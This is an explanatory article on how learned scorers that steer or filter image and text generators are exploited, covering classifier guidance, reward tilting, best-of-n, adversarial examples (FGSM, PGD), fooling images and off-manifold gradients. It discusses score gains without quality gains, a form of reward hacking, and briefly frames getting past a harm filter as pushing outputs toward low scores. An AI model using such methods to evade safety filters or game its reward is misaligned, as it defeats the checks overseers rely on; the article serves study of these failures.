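# How learned scorers are fooled when they steer or filter generative models

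## How do learned scorers steer and filter generated images and text?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images or text resembling the examples it learned from. Developers often pair it with a second network, a learned scorer, which takes an image or a text and returns a number, such as the probability that a picture shows a dog, a prediction of how much people will like a reply, or an estimate of how harmful the reply is. The scorer can steer the generator toward output with high ratings. It can also act as an output filter, blocking whatever it rates as too harmful. The generator without any scorer acting on it is called the "base generator".

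A scorer's output is only an estimate of what people care about, and sometimes a rough one. Exploitation is a rise in the score without a matching rise in quality. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build a preference scorer for images. People compare two images made for the same prompt $c$ and pick the better one. Developers then train the scorer $r$ by modelling the probability that people prefer image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ as $\sigma(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The paper also tests whether popular scorers can tell a right caption from a wrong one when the two differ over where the objects in a picture are. ImageReward got 52.0%, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%, where guessing gets 50%. With scorers like these, an image can get a good rating with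 its objects in the wrong places.

### Classifiers, gradients and diffusion

The simplest scorer is a classifier. Given an image $x$, it returns a probability $p(y|x)$ for each label $y$ on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until the correct labels get high probabilities.

After training a classifier, one can hold its weights fixed and change the picture instead. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \log p(y|x)$, gives the rate at which the log-probability of a label $y$, such as "dog", would rise if each colour value of each pixel increased slightly. Adding a small multiple of this gradient to the picture makes the classifier rate it as more dog-like, but it won't necessarily look more like a dog to a person.

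A diffusion model makes an image out of noise in many small steps. For training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level. At $t=0$ the image is clean, and at the last level, $T$, it is almost entirely noise. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, gives $T=1{,}000$ as the standard choice. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture of image and noise as input and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate an image, the sampler reverses the process. It starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until the image is clean.

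The noise estimate has a second meaning, and guidance depends on it. Up to the network's errors,

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t),$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of noisy images at level $t$. So removing noise amounts to moving the image toward regions where real (noised) data are more common. Papers on diffusion call this gradient "the score", which is unfortunate, since it has nothing to do with a scorer's rating.

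### The guidance rule

A diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet draws images from $p(x)$, which means images of anything. Someone who wants a corgi needs images from $p(x|y)$, with $y$ the label "corgi". Bayes' theorem relates the two:

$$p(x|y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y|x)}{p(y)}$$

Take logarithms, so that the products become sums, and then take the gradient with respect to $x$. The term $\log p(y)$ does not depend on $x$, so its gradient is zero, and what remains is

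$$\nabla_x\log p(x|y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y|x).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and a classifier supplies the second. One can train the two networks separately and add their gradients during sampling. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) showed that this works on ImageNet and called it classifier guidance. The sum has to be right at every noise level, so in practice $x$ is the partly denoised image $x_t$, and they trained their classifier on noisy images. More generally, guidance is any change to the sampling steps that makes the output score higher, usually by adding a scorer's gradient.

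The plain rule turned out to be too weak. In their first experiments the classifier gave the finished samples a probability of around 50% for the desired class, but to the eye the samples did not show that class. They therefore multiplied the classifier's term by a constant $s$, the guidance scale:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x)+s\,\nabla_x\log p(y|x)$$

At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the images a 50% probability of showing the requested class, although people could not find the class in them. A request for Pembroke Welsh corgis, for example, produced unconvincing images. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and also improved the images, and at scale 10 the same request produced mostly recognisable corgis. There was therefore a small gap between score and quality at scale 1, but in this case more guidance closed it.

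The scale $s$ changes the sampler's target to a density proportional to $p(x)\,p(y|x)^s$, since $s\log p(y|x)=\log p(y|x)^s$. Suppose two images are equally likely under the base generator and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Under the target, the first image is 1.5 times as likely as the second at $s=1$, and $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely at $s=10$. Lu calls the scaled rule heuristic because, for any scale other than 1, the sum is no longer the gradient of the true $\log p(x|y)$. A preference rating $r(x)$ can replace the log-probability, which makes the target proportional to $p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))$, the "reward tilt".

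*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a method that trains a single diffusion model both with and without labels, by removing the label from a random share of the training examples. At each sampling step, the method subtracts the model's prediction without the label from its prediction with the label, then multiplies the difference by the guidance scale. By Bayes' theorem, the difference can be used in place of the classifier's gradient.

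The method spread quickly, and Lu lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it. Scorers were still useful, because the method strengthens the prompt's influence but cannot aim at another rating, such as how attractive people find a picture. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, treat reward guidance, which steers toward a preference scorer's rating, as a separate line of current work. The gradient-based version of reward guidance is slow because it has to compute the scorer's gradient back through the entire generator at every step.

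### FID and Inception Score

The two standard metrics for judging whether a larger guidance scale gives better images both rely on Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

The Inception Score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big),$$

where $p(y|x)$ is Inception's verdict on one generated image, $p(y)$ is the average verdict over all of them, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The score is high when Inception puts each image confidently into one class and the images together cover many classes. It takes no account of variety within a class, so a generator that had memorised a small part of ImageNet could still do well.

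The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. Both sets go through Inception, a program records the activations of one of its inner layers, and each set is summed up by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those activations. Then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better.

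Dhariwal and Nichol measured both at 256×256 pixels, for a generator without class labels and one with them. They also measured precision (the fraction of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones) and recall (the fraction of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones).

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
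| Without labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the generator with labels, going from scale 1 to scale 10 improves the Inception Score by half but worsens the FID, nearly doubling it. The images become more typical of their class but much less varied, as the recall column shows. This loss of variety hurts FID but doesn't stop the Inception Score from rising. Using one classifier's gradient to make the images and another classifier to score them is also somewhat troubling, and researchers dispute how much a good FID proves about guided samples.

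### Selecting, fine-tuning and blocking

A scorer can select among finished outputs without changing the sampling steps. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces $n$ candidates for a prompt $c$, and the system keeps the one with the highest rating, $x^*=\arg\max_i r(x_i,c)$. This requires only the scorer's ratings, not its gradients.

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to maximise

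$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,c)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is the average rating minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the generator as it was before fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

An output filter compares the harm score $h(x)$ of each output $x$ with a threshold $\tau$, without changing the generator. If $h(x)$ exceeds $\tau$, the filter blocks $x$ before the user sees it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful output but also more harmless output.

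*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares fine-tuning with best-of-n on one image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The fine-tuned version was trained on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check an image for the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. That training had raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Bhatnagar compared this version with the original model using best-of-16. The scorer was a vision-language model, a network that reads images and text together. It rated each image by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the image showed what the prompt described.

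On 398 new prompts, human checkers found the best-of-16 picks correct less often than a single image from the fine-tuned model, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another. Most of the difference came from prompts that specified a spatial arrangement, such as one object to the left of another. On the other four fifths of the prompts, the two methods did about equally well. Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much compute per prompt, while fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once but adds none for each image.

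Text systems can use the same parts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The language model drafts sixteen replies, a preference scorer trained on people's choices between pairs of replies scores each draft, and the system picks the one with the highest score. Before the reply is sent, a second scorer rates it for harm from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 0.8, a reply that suggests cold water and salt might score 0.01 and pass, while one that recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products might score 0.93 and be replaced with a refusal.

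### Adversarial examples

Guidance, selection and fine-tuning all push output toward high scores, while someone trying to get past a filter pushes it toward low ones. In both cases the scorer judges inputs that a search has selected or altered for their effect on the score. Researchers knew well before diffusion models became popular that classifiers do badly on such inputs.

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a model misjudge it, often through a change too small for people to notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a faint pattern is added. The pattern changes each colour value by no more than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*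 (2019) reprints this example.

How an attacker finds such a pattern depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Most research also bounds the change, commonly with a limit $\epsilon$ on how much any pixel value may change. From here on, $\epsilon$ is this limit and no longer the noise.

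Two white-box attacks are very common. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's error $L$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of that kind and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted PGD as its standard attack.

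Goodfellow and colleagues found that even FGSM's single step raised an ordinary network's error rate to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so high confidence does not show that a classifier is right about an image altered this way.

Robust accuracy is the share of deliberately perturbed inputs that a model still classifies correctly. The figure means little without knowing the attack and the bound on the perturbation's size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives the leaderboard's main bounds as 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The 2026 paper *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists an ImageNet classifier from RobustBench that was built to withstand attacks. It classifies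 79.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 53.1% under AutoAttack.

The attacker's access to the network also matters. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against weaker black-box attacks. All such figures are upper limits, since a better attack might find failures that the tested one missed.

An attack of this kind resembles classifier guidance, since both add a multiple of a classifier's gradient to an image. Ho and Salimans pointed out that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier, and Lu's textbook calls the classifier's term in the guidance rule the "adversarial gradient". One large difference is that a guided sampler also follows the base generator at every step, which pulls the image back toward realistic ones. FGSM and PGD have no such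 term; they start from a real photograph and stay close to it.

Why does steering toward a high score still fool scorers when the generator has learned what real images look like? An output filter is a scorer with a threshold. Does it have the same weakness when someone is trying to get past it?

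## Why does following a scorer's gradient lead to inputs that fool it?

Training fits a scorer's outputs to real examples, so it puts very little constraint on how the score changes in directions in which real images hardly ever differ. The gradient used for guidance includes those directions too. A 224×224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and changing them at random produces static, not another photograph. Real data lie near a thin region of input space called the data manifold, and directions that lead out of it are called off-manifold. If much of a scorer's gradient points off-manifold, following it raises the score mostly by moving the image out of the region where the score is meaningful. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar point when they compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but a façade elsewhere.

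### An example with two inputs

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its true quality is simply $x_1$. Real data vary a lot along $x_1$, with a standard deviation of 1, and barely at all along $x_2$, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Training happens to end with the scorer

$$f(x)=x_1+3x_2.$$

On real data the second term typically contributes about 0.03, so the score's correlation with true quality is above 0.999. The scorer would therefore look excellent in a test on fresh real data.

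The scorer's gradient is $(1,3)$ everywhere. One gradient step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta$ to $x_1$ and $3\eta$ to $x_2$. The score rises by $\eta+3\cdot3\eta=10\eta$, while the quality rises by $\eta$, so 90% of the score gain is spurious. With $\eta=0.1$, the score rises by 1 and the quality by 0.1, and $x_2$ ends up 30 standard deviations from where it started.

The slope along $x_2$ sets both how far the step goes in that direction and how much the score rises per unit of distance. A slope three times as steep therefore accounts for nine tenths of the gain, and a slope of 10 would account for 99%.

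Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed more generally that tilting a linear classifier's boundary along a direction of low variance can make adversarial examples as strong as one likes, with almost no effect on accuracy. They measure the tilt by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two classes' means. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar result, that adversarial examples exist if the angle between the classifier's weights and the true direction is large. In the example above, the angle between $(1,3)$ and $(1,0)$ is about 72 degrees.

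### Where the unwanted slope comes from

One possible reason training leaves a slope of 3 along $x_2$, when 0 would be better, is that it may never change the weights in that direction. Each neuron in a network's first layer multiplies the input by a vector of weights, and gradient descent updates those weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If $x_2$ is zero in every training input, every update is zero along $x_2$ too, so the weight on $x_2$ keeps its random initial value.

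Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this into a theorem. They take a two-layer network with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, and data that lie exactly on a flat subspace, leaving $\ell$ directions in which the data never vary. At any point of the subspace where $k$ neurons are active, the off-manifold part of the gradient has length at least

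$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random starting weights. If half the neurons are active and the data leave 90% of the directions unused, the bound is 0.47, and it does not shrink as the network or the image gets bigger. They also prove that a small off-manifold change actually flips the network's answer, and that the same change works on many inputs. Smaller starting weights reduce the problem, as does an L2 penalty, which charges the network for large weights during training.

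These results rely on strong assumptions. Only the first layer is trained, and the second result requires many more unused directions than neurons, which rules out wide networks. Real images also don't lie on a flat subspace, although CIFAR-10 comes fairly close. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of its 3,072 directions hold 95% of its variance.

### Many small changes add up

With two inputs, the slope along $x_2$ had to be steep to do much harm. An image has so many inputs that very gentle slopes are enough. Take a linear scorer $w\cdot x$ and let each colour value change by at most $\epsilon$. The most effective change moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which raises the score by

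$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Suppose all 150,528 weights have size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Each value then adds about 0.00004 to the score, and together they add 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of a label, that increase raises the label's probability from 50% to 99.7%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.015, so a classifier can be robust to random noise on an image and still be fooled by a very similar image.

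Goodfellow and colleagues offered this sum as the main explanation of adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score of an ordinary image is also a sum over all its values, so it also grows with the number of pixels, and the ratio of the two sums need not change. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, enlarging the images from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels. The linear classifier's error rate was 2.7% at both sizes, and the changes needed to fool it were just as visible in the larger images.

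They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has a left half of random noise and a right half that is all black or all white. The trained classifier puts weight only on the right half, so following its gradient from a black image turns that half grey and then white, at which point the image really does belong to the other class. High dimension without the tilt is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

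The linear explanation is also only approximate for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) direction than along a random one, even within a small distance of the image.

### Off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients

If the gradient misleads because it points off-manifold, a scorer that is insensitive in those directions should have a better gradient. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) made this idea precise in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They wanted to explain the odd finding that classifiers built to withstand attacks have gradients with respect to the image that look meaningful to people. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. For a picture of a bird, a perceptually aligned gradient tends to trace the bird, whereas an ordinary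 classifier's gradient looks like static.

Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that stay on the data manifold at a point $x$. For random noise $u$, let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of $u$ that $P$ removes. A scorer $f$ is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\le\rho_1,$$

so that off-manifold noise accounts for only a small share of the change in score. It has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

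$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho_2,$$

so that only a small share of the squared gradient points off the manifold.

Their first theorem is that the two properties are equal, $\rho_1=\rho_2$, for Gaussian noise in the limit of small variance. For small noise, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f\cdot u$. If the noise has variance $v$ in every direction, the average square of this difference is $v\|\nabla f\|^2$. By the same reasoning, the off-manifold part of the noise gives $v\|\nabla f-P\nabla f\|^2$. The variance $v$ cancels in the ratio of these two quantities.

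In the two-input example, $\nabla f=(1,3)$ and $P\nabla f=(1,0)$. The off-manifold remainder is $(0,3)$, so the misalignment measure is $9/10=0.9$. This equals the spurious share computed earlier because a gradient step of size $\eta$ raises the score by about $\eta\|\nabla f\|^2$, and $\eta\|\nabla f-P\nabla f\|^2$ of that comes from leaving the manifold. For a small step, the misalignment measure is therefore the fraction of the gain that is unrelated to differences among real data.

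Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one, which knows the true distribution of each class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(y|x)=\nabla\log p(x|y)-\sum_j p(j|x)\,\nabla\log p(x|j).$$

Anything that affects all classes equally drops out of the difference. Srinivas and colleagues call this common part the distractor and the rest the signal. A background unrelated to the animal in front of it is an example of a distractor. By the theorem, the optimal gradient lies entirely on the "signal manifold". In the two-input case, suppose $x_1$ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while $x_2$ has the same distribution in both. The optimal log-odds are then $2x_1$, with no slope along $x_2$. However, the optimal classifier is undefined off the manifold, where real data never occur. Srinivas and colleagues address this by spreading the data out with a little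 noise, and they make it part of the definition that each class's gradient lies along the manifold.

To test whether robust training moves real networks in this direction, the researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, in which an attack such as PGD alters the training images and the network learns to label the altered versions correctly. They estimated the manifold's directions at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and then reconstructs them. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Increasing the amount of robust training steadily reduced the off-manifold sensitivity, at first without changing the on-manifold sensitivity. With still more, the on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with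 it.

In the middle range, the gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model. A plausible reason for the order of events is that a penalty on steep slopes conflicts with accuracy along the manifold, where the classifier needs slope to separate the classes, but not off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues have not proved that this happens in deep networks.

### Fooling images and recognisable ones

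The difference between ordinary and robust scorers is easiest to see without a generator, by searching directly for an image with a high score. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this with ordinary classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They mostly used an evolutionary search, which kept the random variations that scored best, but they also used gradient ascent. The resulting images became known as fooling images. With a classifier trained on handwritten digits, images that looked like static or abstract strokes reached a median confidence of 99.99%.

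Classifiers trained on ImageNet were harder to fool. When the search changed pixels independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes still reached 99%. When it built images out of regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Some of these images contained features of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Removing some copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the confidence slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier with the fooling images as a separate category, but new searches kept finding images that fooled it.

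Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, produced recognisable objects by gradient ascent on a robust classifier. They drew a random starting image from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of one class, then used PGD to raise that class's score while staying within a fixed distance of the start. They used the same classifier to fill in missing parts of photographs and to turn rough sketches of animals into fairly realistic pictures. With classifiers trained on only two kinds of picture, they turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges. They used no generator, although the starting image carried some information about the class's typical colours and layout. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a classifier's gradient can be useful even when its accuracy is low.

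The samples look better than they measure. On ImageNet, their Inception Score was 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, but their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the samples are "essentially adversarial examples" and that the resulting high confidence carries over to the Inception network. So following even a robust scorer's gradient can raise a score faster than it improves the image.

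### Does the training loss determine the gradient?

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022), which uses a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model, cites a proof that ordinary training is "oblivious to arbitrary changes in model gradients". The proof, from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020), doesn't apply to guidance, at least as Kawar and colleagues state it.

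A classifier first computes a raw number $f_i(x)$ for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(i|x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network altered so that heatmaps computed from its logits change radically while its probabilities do not.

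Classifier guidance, however, uses the gradient of

$$\log p(y|x)=f_y(x)-\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)},$$

and here $g$ cancels as well. The first term gains $g(x)$, and so does the second. Srinivas and Fleuret state this themselves: the gradient of the loss, which is minus the guidance gradient, does not change. The proof matters for anyone who steers with raw logits.

Whether gradients are taken before or after the conversion to probabilities also matters for interpreting some of the evidence. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju used gradients of the logits, the scores before that conversion, when they compared classifiers with diffusion models. Srinivas and Fleuret also used logits in an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained four versions of one network. In two of them, they treated the logits as describing how common each image is within its class, and pushed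 this description toward the real data in one and away from it in the other. They then ran gradient ascent on each network's logits and had an independent classifier label the results.

| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images that the independent classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Pushed toward the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
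| Penalty on steep gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The second and fourth networks differ by less than two percentage points in accuracy, but following their logits leads to very different images. None of the images looked realistic.

An appendix to the same paper gives a separate argument that does apply to the loss gradient. Adding a small, rapid ripple, $a\sin(\omega x)$, changes the loss by at most $a$, but can change the gradient by as much as $a\omega$ for each input value. With $a=0.001$ and $\omega=10{,}000$, the gradient can change by up to 10. Such a ripple could send a sampler in useless directions, but it cannot explain large spurious gains because moving from the bottom of a ripple to the top adds only $2a$.

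The two-input example gives a better argument for Kawar and colleagues' conclusion. If $x_2$ is zero in all the training data, adding $3x_2$ to just one class's logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss on those data. But it does change the gradient of $\log p(y|x)$, and the spurious gain grows with every step along it.

The classifiers used for guidance, however, train on noisy images, and noise does vary along $x_2$. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the term $3x_2$ would typically shift the score by 1.5, so training would tend to remove it. Training should therefore constrain the slope least near the end of sampling, when little noise is left. Training on noise gives weaker protection in high dimension, because random changes to many values mostly cancel, as in the 0.015 computed earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues found similarly weak protection with handwritten digits.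 FGSM caused an error rate of 89.4% on an ordinary network, 86.2% on one trained with random noise of the same size, and 17.9% on one trained on adversarial examples.

### Features that predict the label but mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the unwanted slope often comes from patterns that help the model predict the label, rather than from a flaw that training failed to remove. The paper defines a feature as any function of the image, and calls it useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker makes the worst small change they can to the image. Datasets also contain useful features that are not robust, which are patterns too faint for people to see, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them.

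In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose another class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every image in a class received the same wrong label, so everything visible to people pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got 43.7%. The second network learned something from the alterations that applied to real images, which suggests they were not just meaningless quirks of the first classifier.

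The two-input example also fits this account. Suppose the class averages are still $+1$ and $-1$ along $x_1$, but are now $+0.0003$ and $-0.0003$ along $x_2$. For Gaussian classes like these, the optimal weight on each input can be taken as half the difference between the class averages, divided by the variance. This gives 1 for $x_1$ and $0.0003/0.0001=3$ for $x_2$, so the best possible classifier ranks inputs by exactly $x_1+3x_2$. Using $x_2$ improves its accuracy by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but 90% of the score gain from a gradient step still comes from $x_2$ and is as spurious as before.

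The two accounts would lead to different results if a second scorer were trained from a different random start. If the slope is left over from random starting weights, the second scorer should have a different slope, and inputs that fool the first should mostly fail to fool the second. If the slope comes from patterns in the data, both scorers will have learned them and the same inputs will fool both. Making a scorer robust should reduce its accuracy somewhat if that means giving up a predictive feature, but not if it only removes a leftover slope.

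The evidence suggests that both happen. Nguyen and colleagues found some fooling images that scored at least 99.99% on two separate networks, and others that fooled only one. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for other causes. They point to adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks, and a new network trained on these examples learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features are truly useful, because the experiments extract them from classifiers trained on labels.

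The most direct test is in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which attacked a CIFAR-10 network and checked whether each successful adversarial example also changed the predictions of four other copies, trained identically from different random starts. If those predictions hardly changed, the example counted as a "bug" of the one network. With changes of at most 1/255 per colour value, 51.4% of successful examples were bugs by the paper's middle threshold. The share fell to 32.3% at 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. The bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped or slightly rotated examples designed not to transfer, about 86% went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

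I would not take the 0.1% as proof that nearly all the shared weakness consists of predictive features, because the copies have the same architecture and training data and could share weaknesses for other reasons. The trend still matters for guidance, which changes an image by far more than 8/255. If it continues for changes that large, a second scorer trained on the same data will often be fooled along with the first.

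## Why does the generator's own knowledge of real data not prevent this?

The generator's own step keeps pulling the image back toward realistic ones, which in principle should prevent most of these failures. But the sampler may not draw from the intended distribution, because exact guidance requires too much computation (sampler error). The scorer may also be wrong about perfectly realistic images (scorer error), in which case even a flawless sampler would produce bad samples with high scores.

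### What a flawless sampler would do

The target of guidance is the reward tilt, proportional to $p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))$. It has a simple form if the generator is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and the score is linear, $r(x)=w\cdot x$. The gradient of the tilt's log-density is

$$-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+\lambda w.$$

The first term pulls samples back toward the generator's mean, and the second pushes them toward higher scores. The two cancel at $x=\mu+\lambda\Sigma w$, and the tilted distribution is a Gaussian centered there with the same covariance as before. The average sample therefore moves by $\lambda\Sigma w$, whereas following the raw gradient would move it along $w$. The factor $\Sigma$ shrinks the push in every direction where real data hardly vary.

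For the earlier scorer $x_1+3x_2$ with $\lambda=2$, raising the standard deviation along $x_2$ tenfold, to 0.1, makes the effect visible. The variances are then 1 and 0.01, and the shift is $(2,\,0.06)$. The score rises by $2+3\times0.06=2.18$, of which 0.18, about 8%, is spurious, compared with 90% for the raw gradient. With the original standard deviation of 0.01, the tilt's spurious share would be below 0.1%.

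On real data, the score has variance $1+9\times0.01=1.09$, of which $x_2$ contributes 0.09, also about 8%. Under the exact tilt, the spurious share of the gain equals the share of the score's variance on real data that is unrelated to quality. An ordinary test on fresh real data would therefore show how much exploitation to expect. For non-Gaussian generators, the same relation holds as long as $\lambda$ is small.

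A large $\lambda$ still causes trouble because the shift grows with $\lambda$ without limit. At $\lambda=10$, the average sample is at $x_1=10$, ten standard deviations from the average real image. The shift is in the right direction, but no real data lie near that point, so neither network has learned anything about it.

Real generators seem to give some of this protection. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) searched for images that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. They changed Stable Diffusion's starting noise and encoded prompt rather than editing pixels directly. They report that the diffusion model strongly favoured meaningful changes over adversarial ones, even with classifiers that had no robust training. They also edited photographs this way to change the classifier's answer. Participants in a user study judged 76.0% of these edits realistic, compared with 40.4%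 for an earlier diffusion method that needs a robust classifier.

Besides relying on the generator, Augustin and colleagues averaged the classifier's predictions over 16 random crops of each image, with a little noise added, specifically to discourage adversarial results. They remark in an appendix that the generator offers protection, but they did not measure how much of the benefit came from the generator and how much from the crops.

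### What exact guidance requires

The scorer rates finished images, but the sampler has to act on noisy ones. A noisy image $x_t$ could still turn into many different finished images $x_0$. To reach the tilt exactly, each step has to use the gradient

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

where the average runs over all the finished images that $x_t$ could become, each weighted by its probability.

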